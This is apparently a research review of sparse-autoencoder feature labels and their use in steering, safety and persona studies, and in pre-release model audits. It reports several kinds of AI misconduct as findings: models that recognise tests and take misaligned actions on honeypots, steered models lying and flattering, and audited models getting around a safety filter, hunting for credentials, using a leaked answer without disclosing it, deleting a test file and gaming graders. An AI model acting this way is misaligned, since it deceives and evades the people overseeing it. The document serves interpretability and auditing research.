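Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, steered Gemma 3 12B with language features and reported that this made it more accurate on tasks in other languages. For each language, they chose the three features whose average activation in that language differed most from their average in the other languages. They combined these features' decoder directions into one vector and added it to the last layer's output just before the model answered.

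| Test | Possible answers | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA: choose the likelier cause or effect | 2 | 54.5% | 65.8% |
| XNLI: decide whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | 45.6% | 49.8% |
| PAWS-X: decide whether two sentences mean the same | 2 | 54.8% | 62.6% |

Wang and Koehn point out that the gains can't come from changing the language of the reply, because the model only had to choose a letter. But the gains don't show better understanding either. After the last layer, Gemma only rescales the activation vector and converts it into a score for each token. Apart from the rescaling, which can't change which answer wins, the difference between the scores for A and B is

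(u_A − u_B) · (h + αv) = (u_A − u_B) · h + α (u_A − u_B) · v

Here h is the activation vector for the question, v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and u_A and u_B are the fixed weights that give the two scores. The last term is the same for every question in a language, so steering can only make the model choose A more often or B more often. If the model had been choosing A too often, steering it towards B would raise its accuracy without improving its understanding of the text.

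The same argument applies to XNLI, where steering adds a fixed amount to each of three scores. One of Wang and Koehn's controls, multiplying h by a constant, fits this account. It can't change which answer has the highest score, and it left accuracy almost unchanged. Steering at layer 6 gave a similar gain on XCOPA's validation questions, but that result could have a different cause because later layers can process a change made there.

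The chosen features also depend partly on the writing system. When Wang and Koehn rewrote Chinese questions in Latin letters, the Chinese features fired less strongly, so a feature labelled "Chinese text" may respond partly to Chinese characters.

### Safety

Many features in safety clusters respond to text about harm, which is different from controlling whether the model behaves harmfully. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) released labels for 1,758 features that respond to such text, from SAEs trained on Qwen2.5 3B. The features cover pornography, politics, violence and terror.

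The researchers started with 10,000 pairs of queries. In each pair, one query contained a risky concept, and a language model had rewritten the other to leave it out while changing as little else as possible. For example, a description of a shooting game mentions "terrorist organizations", and its rewritten version mentions "enemy forces". The researchers kept a feature if it passed two thresholds:

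- **Precision above 0.75:** of all the queries that activate the feature, more than three quarters contain the concept.
- **Recall above 0.2:** the feature fires on more than a fifth of the queries that contain the concept.

Suppose a feature fires on 30 of 100 queries about terrorism and on 8 of their rewritten versions. Its precision is 30/38, or 0.79, and its recall is 0.30, so it passes. The recall threshold is set low because one feature usually covers only part of a broad concept.

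The pairs do not isolate the concept perfectly. One obscene insult became "What is the problem with your behavior?", which removes the swearing and the informal tone as well as the insult. A feature for swear words could therefore be mistaken for a feature for insults. As with detection scores, precision would be much lower on ordinary text, where such content is rare.

The number of safety features depends heavily on how many features the SAE allows to be active at a time. The researchers trained TopK SAEs of the same width on the MLP output at layer 17, varying only the number of active features. They found 366 safety features with 20 active at a time, 1,160 with 200, 264 with 1,000 and none with 2,000.

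Weng and colleagues scored the labels by simulation. To save computation, they split each text into eight segments and had a language model predict whether each segment would activate the feature, instead of predicting a value for every token. This cut the generated text by about 55 per cent, and the scores correlated at 0.8 with those from the token-by-token method.

DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the three labelling models, with an average of 0.33. About 80 per cent of its labels scored above 0.2, the researchers' threshold for considering a feature interpretable. This threshold is low, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance. Many of the labels probably name the right subject but don't predict accurately when the feature fires.

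The labels can be quite specific, and those for pornography include adult website addresses, classification tags and slang for sex workers. The researchers asked the model about the purpose of 20 adult websites and compared its answers with the activations of three features. One feature seemed to track the sites' content and the other two the form of their addresses. All three barely activated for OnlyFans, even though the model confidently identified it as an adult site, so weak activation of a safety feature doesn't mean that the model has failed to recognise the risk.

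In another example, the model refused a request about trafficking a child when it was written in English but gave a harmful answer when it was written in Hindi. One feature for sexual exploitation and trafficking had an activation of 0.62 on the English request and 0 on the Hindi one, and several related features were also weaker in Hindi. The researchers concluded that the model did not understand the concept well in Hindi. This is plausible, but they did not report strengthening the features on the Hindi request to see whether the model would then refuse.

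Refusal depends on more than detecting harmful text. A feature for bombs can fire strongly on a news report without affecting the answer, because the report may give the model no reason to refuse. Interventions, such as Galichin and colleagues' removal of a refusal direction, provide better evidence about refusal than feature activations do. Weng and colleagues describe their steering tests as preliminary and limited to a few features.

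Deception features are easy to misread for the same reason. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has the label "treacherous turns", a term for an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to turn on people. The passages that activate it most strongly include complaints about companies that introduce adverts once they dominate a market. A related feature, for biding one's time and hiding one's strength, activates on stories about characters waiting for revenge.

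Such features can still change what the model does. When Templeton and colleagues raised a secrecy feature to five times its maximum activation, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user. When a user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", Claude without steering explained that the saying was old, but with a flattery feature raised it called the user "an unmatched genius".

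Strengthening a feature does not always have the effect its label suggests. One feature, labelled "gender bias awareness", fires on discussions of gender imbalance in professions, such as the small number of male nurses. When the researchers strengthened it, Claude said that a sentence about a nurse would typically continue with "she" or "her", and explained that most nurses have historically been women. A reader might have expected from the label that the model would become more careful.

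The researchers also told Claude to forget something, which it can't do, and it falsely replied that it had. A feature for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. A search limited to features with "lie" or "deception" in their labels would have missed this feature. Safe-SAIL does not cover deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

### Persona

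In Chopra's taxonomy, the persona cluster contains greetings, apologies and offers of help. In work by OpenAI and others, a persona feature represents a character the model can adopt, such as a villain or a helpful assistant. A politeness feature may affect how a reply opens, while a character feature may affect what the model will recommend.

Interest in character features grew out of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In the first known case, GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A copy of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

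To find the features responsible, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o:

1. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen.
2. They averaged these increases over nine misaligned models and kept 1,000 features with large increases.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and graded the replies.
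4. They adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10 per cent of replies were incoherent, then kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The feature with the greatest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, had only the tenth-largest increase in activation. In ordinary documents, it fires most strongly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Adding the feature to GPT-4o made it reply like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

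Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Others have labels such as "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", which have no obvious connection to harmful behaviour. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that further training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. They think this makes the model behave badly in other ways too, because those characters do. Consistent with this explanation, another OpenAI model, o3-mini, sometimes referred to itself in its reasoning as a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona, after reinforcement learning had rewarded it for bad answers.

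The toxic persona feature may also give early warning of misalignment. The change in its activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is partly because the researchers chose the feature for its increased activation in many of the same models.

A second test mixed good and bad training data. The feature became clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The increased activity at 5 per cent is therefore a warning that more bad data would cause harm.

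The researchers repeated the search using only the text of the fine-tuning datasets, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. This matters for auditing because an auditor may not know what bad behaviour to look for. The researchers still needed the prompts to test which of those 100 features affected behaviour.

### Features of the helpful assistant

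Training on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 features whose activations had fallen most. Strengthening some of them made the misaligned models behave well again. Many of the ten most effective features respond to advice, explanations or answers to questions, though one responds to sad news and another to legal and financial documents.

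The feature that had weakened most also had the greatest effect. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, with less than 1 per cent of replies incoherent. Its label from web text is "explanatory content". In chats, it fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it makes replies clearer and more neutral. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature, but nothing in its web-text label would lead a model sorting features by those labels to connect it with a persona.

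For many of these assistant features, adding them restores good behaviour more easily than removing them causes bad behaviour. Adding the misaligned persona features causes bad behaviour, and removing them restores good behaviour. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

### Why the largest change can miss the cause

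A feature may change a lot during fine-tuning without causing the new behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to select features by their likely effect instead. They took pairs of good and bad replies from one misaligned model to the same prompts. For each feature, they estimated how much it had contributed to each reply:

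δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, a is the activation vector on a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation vector over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the reply with respect to the activation vector. A feature gets a high score if it is unusually active and increasing it would make the reply more likely. The researchers averaged δ over the prompt for each reply, then subtracted the good reply's average from the bad reply's.

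The 100 highest-scoring features included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 features whose activations had changed most. The formula is only an approximation, so the researchers still tested each feature by steering.

The top feature's label differs greatly from its effect. GPT-5 described the texts that activate it as "long-form political argumentation", but steering with it produced violent and extreme rhetoric and raised misalignment in a previously aligned model by 53 percentage points. It also ranked first in a separate test of models that wrongly endorse a user's beliefs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature.

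The next table adds a column with estimates of which cluster from Chopra's list a sorting model would assign to each feature if it saw only a description of the activating text.

| Feature | Activating text | Effect of strengthening it | Likely cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, toxic persona | Toxic speech by dubious characters | Replies like a comic villain | Safety |
| GPT-4o, assistant persona | Instructions and explanations | Clear, practical advice | Structure or Collateral |
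| Provocative feature | Political argument | Violent or extreme rhetoric | Collateral |
| Qwen2.5 7B, feature 129593 | Cruelty and torture | Claims to enjoy causing pain | Safety |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feature 110281 | Requests for nonsense | Absurd advice | Collateral |

None of these features would clearly belong in Chopra's persona cluster. Fine-tuning could change the model's character while barely changing that cluster, or change its greetings without affecting its character.

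### Replications in open models

The last two features in the table come from Arditi and Chen's partial replication in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and measured how this changed the activation vectors just before each reply. They looked for the features whose decoder directions best matched the change, and chose ten from each model using labels, steering tests and their own judgement.

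The Llama features include one for prompts that tell the assistant to be evil. When the researchers strengthened this feature and asked Llama for its one wish, Llama's answer was a nuclear meltdown. Another feature fires on "AntiGPT" prompts, which tell the model to behave in the opposite way to normal, but also on opposites and antonyms in general. The most relevant Qwen features include two for sarcasm and one for fictional villains such as Sauron.

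Setting all ten features to zero reduced misalignment in both models but did not eliminate it. The Llama features also became more active in a copy trained on good medical advice, though less so than in the misaligned copy. This result surprised Arditi and Chen, and it suggests that some of the increase came from fine-tuning on medical questions rather than from the quality of the answers.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with this problem by comparing a model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice in the same field. They did this for four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Most of the 200 features that changed most had no clear connection to alignment and concerned things like prompt structure and how a conversation is organised. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm,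 manipulation and roleplay consistently rose, while those for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

The researchers used the labels to choose about 30 features per model for steering, and 20 per cent of these caused misalignment. The one with the largest effect was a jailbreak persona feature in Gemma 3 27B, which made 62 per cent of replies misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. How much a feature changed did not predict its effect.

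The labels did help the researchers choose which features to test. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 random features from the same lists of most-changed features. At the best strength for each feature, the random ones made at most 0.2 per cent of replies misaligned on average, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for those chosen by label. Most of the features chosen by label still had little effect, so testing remained necessary.

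Weakening a feature that causes misalignment does not always remove the misalignment. In Gemma 2 9B, weakening a feature for megalomaniac declarations cut misalignment to about 1 per cent, whatever the subject of the bad advice. But weakening the feature that had caused the most misalignment in that model did not consistently restore good behaviour.

Vetter and colleagues also looked for the kind of training text that might have produced the harmful features. The models' training data is not public, so they searched a million web documents from an open collection for those that activated the features most strongly. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and the deliberate use of power to cause harm.

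Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the same content as instructions and replies. Training on those did cause misalignment, even in models other than the one whose features were used to select the documents. The subject matter alone was not enough, so the question-and-answer format or the style of model-written text may also matter, but the experiment did not separate the two.

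## How have labelled features been used to audit models before release?

OpenAI's persona studies began with models that already behaved badly, but an auditor checking a new model doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. Two of Anthropic's system cards, which are developer reports on a new model's abilities and risks, describe using labelled SAE features in such audits. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers ranked features by how much their activation had risen during training and then read the labels. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use, researchers listed worrying concepts and then looked for features that matched them.

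### Which features rose in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The SAE had more than a million features, judging by their index numbers. Its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on copies saved at other points in training, so the SAE did not break down as training went on, though individual features may still have changed their meaning.

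The researchers ran several sets of prompts through an early snapshot and the final model. They averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens in a set and ranked the features by how much this average rose between the two. A language model wrote most of the labels, but people relabelled some features of interest, based on the text that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted.

Four of the prompt sets test whether a model will misbehave. One consists of honeypots, staged scenarios that give an AI agent a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. The others concern blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes. The table shows the rank of features among the ten largest increases on each test. It includes every label that appears on at least two of these top-ten lists, plus "fictional content and entities". An asterisk marks a label that people rewrote.

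| Label | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content* | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text* | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety* | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities* | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay* | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful "how to" requests | 5 | – | – | 2 |
| Colons after JSON field names | 6 | – | 4 | 4 |
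| Structured document formatting | 4 | – | 2 | – |
| Word fragments and partial tokens | 3 | – | 5 | – |
| Personal storytelling in chats | – | 9 | – | 7 |

Anthropic took the first four features as evidence of growing test awareness, meaning the model increasingly represented these scenarios as artificial. The feature for fake content activates on false statements and made-up terms. The feature for machine-generated text makes the model more likely to output "lorem", the first word of a well-known placeholder text. Rationalism here means an online movement with a strong interest in AI risk, so text about it often discusses tests of AI systems.

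The honeypot result is the most informative because the researchers measured it on the prompts alone. On the other three tests they included the model's replies, so a feature's activation could have risen because the final model more often wrote that it was being tested. But the honeypots closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, which may explain some of the rise.

Results on two control sets suggest that the four features did not become more active on all kinds of text. Feature activations barely changed on documents like those in the original training text. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but the features that rose most there mainly tracked parts of a conversation's layout, such as the first word of a user's message.

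The researchers found similar signs without the SAE. They exaggerated the differences between the output scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. After this change, replies more often included a statement that a honeypot was a test, and the statement often appeared earlier.

The four features account for 10 of the 40 places on the lists, and formatting features account for about as many. A count by cluster, like Chopra's, would have made formatting look like one of the main changes. A model sorting by label might also have put "machine-generated text" under Collateral, even though it was part of the audit's main finding.

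The feature for sexual roleplay rose more than any other on the tests about financial crimes, which is harder to explain. The card includes no explanation. The feature may respond to roleplay in general, in which case even the rewritten label is too narrow.

The researchers also looked at features whose activation fell. On the honeypots, these included a feature for mystical and often harmful AI characters and another for jailbreak prompts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model's alignment had really improved. On questions about the model's opinions, a feature for AI self-reflection fell the most, so post-training may have made the model less inclined to reflect on itself.

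### Suppressing test awareness

A rise in test awareness matters if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. To check whether this was happening, the researchers suppressed 14 vectors, one at a time, and watched for misaligned actions. Four were the features from the rankings. Six were other SAE features, found less systematically, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The last four came from pairs of prompts, for example by taking the activation vector for a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and subtracting the vector for a sentence announcing a real one.

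For an SAE feature, the researchers changed the activation vector h on every token to

h̃ = h − cR d / ‖d‖

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, R is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and c sets the strength. For a given c, the vectors added for each SAE feature therefore had the same length. The four vectors from prompt pairs kept their different lengths, so their effects are difficult to compare with those of the features.

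| Test | Replies mentioning a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Highest rate of misaligned actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions reached 8 or 9 per cent for the most effective vectors, but was zero or between 1 and 5 per cent for most. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance to the model.

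Even the highest rate was below that of Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions on about 11 per cent of the same prompts without steering. Sonnet 4's rate on research sabotage was over 40 per cent. Anthropic concluded that test awareness explains only part of the newer model's improvement over Sonnet 4.

The sample is small, and the reported figures somewhat favour the hypothesis. The model gave one reply per prompt, so a rate of 1 per cent is a single reply. The highest rate is the best result from 14 attempts, and the researchers chose steering strengths that gave large effects without making the text incoherent. As in Zhang and colleagues' test on maths problems, random features are a weak control. Suppressing features that are just as active on the honeypots, such as the one for JSON colons, would be a better one.

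The researchers also steered the model in 50 longer simulations, in which another model set up situations to test for bad behaviour. Suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

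The feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" might fire because someone in the scenario is doing wrong, whether or not the scenario looks staged. It promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" as well as "fake", and the tests contain plenty of suspicious conduct. If so, suppressing the feature would make the model less sensitive to wrongdoing, which could also lead to misaligned actions. Anthropic considered a similar possibility, that its vectors mix test awareness with ethics, and could not rule it out.

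Two results from the longer simulations count against this explanation. The vector for fictional rather than real scenarios also increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, although the sentences used to derive it contain nothing suspicious. In one simulation with the feature suppressed, the model used forbidden data while stating that this broke the rules, so it could still recognise the violation.

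### How well the features predicted behaviour

The researchers also tested whether the four features predicted behaviour without steering. They had an earlier snapshot of the model answer each of the 100 honeypot prompts ten times, because the final model produced too few replies that did not mention a test.

Among replies that did not mention a test, the features' activations separated aligned from misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. Activations measured on the prompts alone were even weaker predictors. Anthropic concluded that the features account for only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

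The audit also found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but the researchers warned that this does not rule out deception. A ranking by change would miss a deception feature that was equally active before and after post-training, or one that the SAE had never learned. Someone reading the labels could also overlook a deception feature with an uninformative label. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, the feature that was active before a false statement had a label about inner conflict.

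### Searching Claude Mythos Preview for listed concepts

For Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers used SAE features to monitor the model during post-training. The SAE came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The procedure had five steps:

1. List concepts of concern, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, test awareness and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Use pairs of contrasting texts to find features for each.
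2. Sample transcripts from post-training and record each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if this value is in the 99th percentile of a reference set.
4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts, and remove groups in which the feature fired only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
5. Search the remaining groups for concerning behaviour and read the worst cases by hand.

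In step 4, Claude judges each case from the transcript instead of relying on the label, so it can handle examples like the deception feature that fires on a spy novel.

If the transcripts resemble the reference set, the threshold in step 3 flags about 1 per cent of them for each feature, whether or not anything is wrong. With 50 unrelated features, about 39 per cent of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would have at least one flag. Real features overlap, so the figure would be lower in practice. Longer transcripts are more likely to be flagged because they contain more tokens on which a feature could reach a high value. A flag is therefore a reason to look at a transcript, and finding misconduct depends mostly on the later steps.

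Anthropic describes a few of the many flagged episodes. In one, a feature for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched for files about how its work would be scored. In another, features for snooping and bypassing security fired as the model found a way to run commands outside its normal tools.

In a third, less clear episode, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing fired as the model emptied some files that it had no tool to delete. The tool was missing because of a bug, and emptying the files was a valid solution to the task. The researchers were still concerned that rewarding such behaviour might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as moral.

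The card does not give the share of flagged transcripts that contained real misconduct, so readers cannot tell how often a flag was a false alarm. These results would also miss any misconduct that activated none of the chosen features.

Detailed readings of single transcripts provide better evidence that some labels fit. In one, the model's search accidentally exposed an answer it was not supposed to read, and the model used the answer without disclosing this. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. Features for cheating and for holding privileged information became strongly active only after the answer appeared. The task was the same throughout, so its subject can't explain the change.

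In another transcript, features for secrecy and policy violations fired while the model planned a way around a safety filter, although its text mentioned neither. A separate tool, which describes activation vectors in words, indicated that the model treated its plan as legitimate. The researchers therefore concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a judgement that doing so was wrong.

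These analyses used several early versions of the model. Anthropic believes the model's overly aggressive actions became much rarer and less severe in the final version.

### Strengthening a feature for unsafe code

One feature in the Mythos Preview audit is labelled "unsafe and risky code". It was active while the model searched for login credentials it did not have, and peaked when the model suggested an especially intrusive method. Based on the label, a reader would expect strengthening the feature to produce more of this behaviour.

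The researchers resampled the model's behaviour in that session at different steering strengths. Weakening the feature reduced the hunting because the model did not consider it and continued the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the hunting sharply, because the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

The label fits the text that activates the feature but does not indicate these effects. Counting only credential searches would not have revealed the difference either, since steering in both directions reduced them. The researchers saw it because they also counted refusals.

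Other features for forbidden actions followed a similar pattern. In some settings, strengthening a feature moderately made the misaligned action more common, while strengthening it further made the action rarer. A test at a single strength could therefore show either effect.

Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a forbidden action and its bad connotations. Increasing a feature slightly makes the action more salient and more likely, while increasing it a lot triggers a refusal. As evidence, the researchers compared the unsafe-code feature with vectors for many emotions. The ten most similar vectors were all for unpleasant, agitated emotions, and the closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged".

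This supporting evidence is suggestive but weak. The highest cosine similarity between an emotion vector and the feature was only 0.13, or an angle of about 83 degrees. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually even closer to a right angle, so the two are probably somewhat related, but the vector accounts for less than 2 per cent of the feature's squared length.

Labels were also a poor guide to which vectors would affect destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers tested SAE features that looked relevant, along with vectors for emotions and personality traits. Only three groups of vectors had reliable effects, and all three were for emotions or personality traits. Vectors for calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less before acting. Vectors for frustration and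 a cautious personality made them rarer.

### Features whose effects changed

The Sonnet 4.5 audit ranked features by how much their activation rose during training. This ranking is easiest to interpret if a feature affects behaviour the same way before and after training. For Mythos Preview, the researchers found that individual features' effects often changed during post-training, and they found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in its activation.

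The researchers wanted to explain why some kinds of misconduct became more common. To measure the change, they cut off transcripts just before a misaligned action and had both the base model and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and taking unrequested actions increased most, while deception and destructive actions decreased slightly. The base model had to continue text written by a later version, which may have encouraged bad behaviour from the start.

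The features did not explain these changes well. The researchers could sometimes explain them with a simpler method, searching the training data for phrases and commands typical of the behaviour and finding examples that had directly rewarded it. Anthropic suspects that at least some of the misconduct came from such examples rather than from a general change inside the model.

### The part people played

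People rewrote the labels of five features in the Sonnet 4.5 rankings. All five were on the lists for misalignment tests, where they fill 13 of the 40 places. The lists for flattery and ordinary chat questions, which have 20 places in total, contain no rewritten labels. Anthropic used four of the five features as evidence of test awareness.

Automatic labels are often vague or wrong, so it makes sense to rewrite them for important features. But a person who knows that a feature rose on staged tests may be more likely to see "fake" or "fictional" in the text that activates it. The card does not give the original labels, so readers can't see how much the rewriting changed. A fairer procedure would have people label a mix of rising and random features without knowing which were which.

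The Mythos Preview audit limited this freedom by starting from a list of concepts, but the researchers also added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts, and they chose which episodes to describe. Their examples show that the method can find real misconduct, but not how common such misconduct is or how much of it the method misses.

### What replaced SAE features in later audits

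Later in 2026, Anthropic used other tools for similar work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that researchers monitored post-training with probes, which are classifiers trained to detect chosen concepts in activation vectors. They ran the probes on every transcript for most of post-training. They examined the flagged transcripts mainly with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation vector in words.

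By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 used no SAE features in its analysis of model internals. Claude investigated transcripts with a natural-language autoencoder, as it had for Claude Opus 5, and people reviewed the patterns it found.

The Mythos Preview audit suggests one reason for the change. In one transcript, the model deleted a test file, and the tool that describes activations in words indicated reasoning about a grader on about 10 per cent of the tokens. The researchers found an SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspected the SAE was too small to have learned one. The descriptions could also have been wrong, since the tool sometimes invents details, but the researchers trusted them because they recurred on so many tokens.

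Researchers using probes do not need to search for a matching feature, because they choose the concept before training the probe. A probe's name can still be misleading about what it detects. During the June audit, a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had copied from a reference solution and presented the copying as ordinary engineering. Anthropic had not expected that probe to find this behaviour.

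## How reliable are the labels and the clusters built on them?

Anthropic's auditors could read transcripts and rewrite a few important labels by hand. Most studies involve too many features for that, so they depend on automatic labels and a sorting model. Their results are reliable only if labels would get similar scores in a second test, features fire on new text that fits their labels, and the sorting model puts few features in the wrong cluster.

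### Do repeated tests give the same score?

Van der Ben and colleagues checked whether simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores are repeatable by changing one part of the labelling process at a time. They tested up to 267 features from each of two SAEs, one for the small model Pythia 160M and one for Apertus 8B. They varied:

- the corpus (the Pile, other web text, Wikipedia or code from GitHub)
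- the passages, with five random draws of ten from each feature's 100 strongest
- the labelling model (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label, using three paraphrases with the same meaning

They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the scores between features, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score across repeated tests. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time it is tested, and 0 means the apparent differences between features are all noise. Researchers usually call values below 0.5 poor and values above 0.75 good. An estimate can be negative if the features' average scores differ less than they would from noise alone. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

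| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Passages drawn | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Drawing different passages from the same corpus changed every score greatly, while rewording a label had little effect on simulation or detection scores. All five draws for one Pythia feature led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, so the spread in its simulation scores, from −0.18 to 0.73, must come from the test passages.

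Some of this instability may come from how the researchers drew the passages. The average simulation score for Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. With more than 200 features, independent draws should give averages within a few hundredths of each other. The same two draws also gave the highest and lowest averages for Apertus, at 0.46 and −0.13. Each draw may have taken the same positions from every feature's ranked list of passages, for example because of a shared random seed. A shift shared by all features lowers the ICC for draws, because the ICC treats it as noise within each feature.

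The order of the features was also unstable, which a shift shared by all of them would not explain. On simulation, the ten best features from two different draws had less than one feature in common on average, which is no better than chance. When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten best features on detection stayed the same.

The average detection score barely moved between draws, but each test used only 20 passages, so a single different answer changes a feature's score by 0.05. That is about the standard deviation between features, so the test is too short to tell most of them apart. Using more passages would probably raise the ICC.

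Changing the corpus can change a feature's label. One Pythia feature had a label about bacterial species on the Pile and another about computer viruses on GitHub code. Both labels may be right, because the feature could respond to infection in general, but a sorting model might put the first under medicine and the second under code or safety.

A feature in Apertus had even more varied labels: titles and headings on the Pile, the ends of phrases on other web text, passive constructions on Wikipedia, and assembly code on GitHub. All four had detection scores between 0.60 and 0.65, too close to justify preferring one label, or one cluster, over another. Comparing the labels with an embedding model would not have revealed the disagreement either, since their average cosine similarity was 0.81.

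Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs. The design accounted for at most 3 per cent of the variance in scores in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and 15 per cent in the eighth. If two studies report different label scores for their SAEs, the difference may well come from the labelling process.

### Why an average can be stable when single scores are not

Chanin tested the benchmarks in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs. One benchmark labels a random sample of features and averages the labels' scores. Chanin ran it five times on the same dictionary of about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, with a different random seed each time. The five results averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004.

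The average score can be stable even when the scores for single features have large errors. If each feature's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.13, the average over 1,000 features has an error of 0.13 / √1,000, or about 0.004. Averaging shrinks errors this much only if they are independent, which is why the simulation averages in van der Ben and colleagues' experiment could still move so much. A stable average can help compare whole dictionaries, but checking whether one deception feature has the right label requires a reliable score for that feature.

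Even for whole dictionaries, a repeatable score may not be informative. Chanin trained SAEs with four values of a single setting, three times each. The average label score could not reliably distinguish the four values because it varied too much between training runs and between snapshots of the same run. Chanin also checked some of the benchmarks using artificial data with known features, but could not check label scores this way because artificial features have no text to describe.

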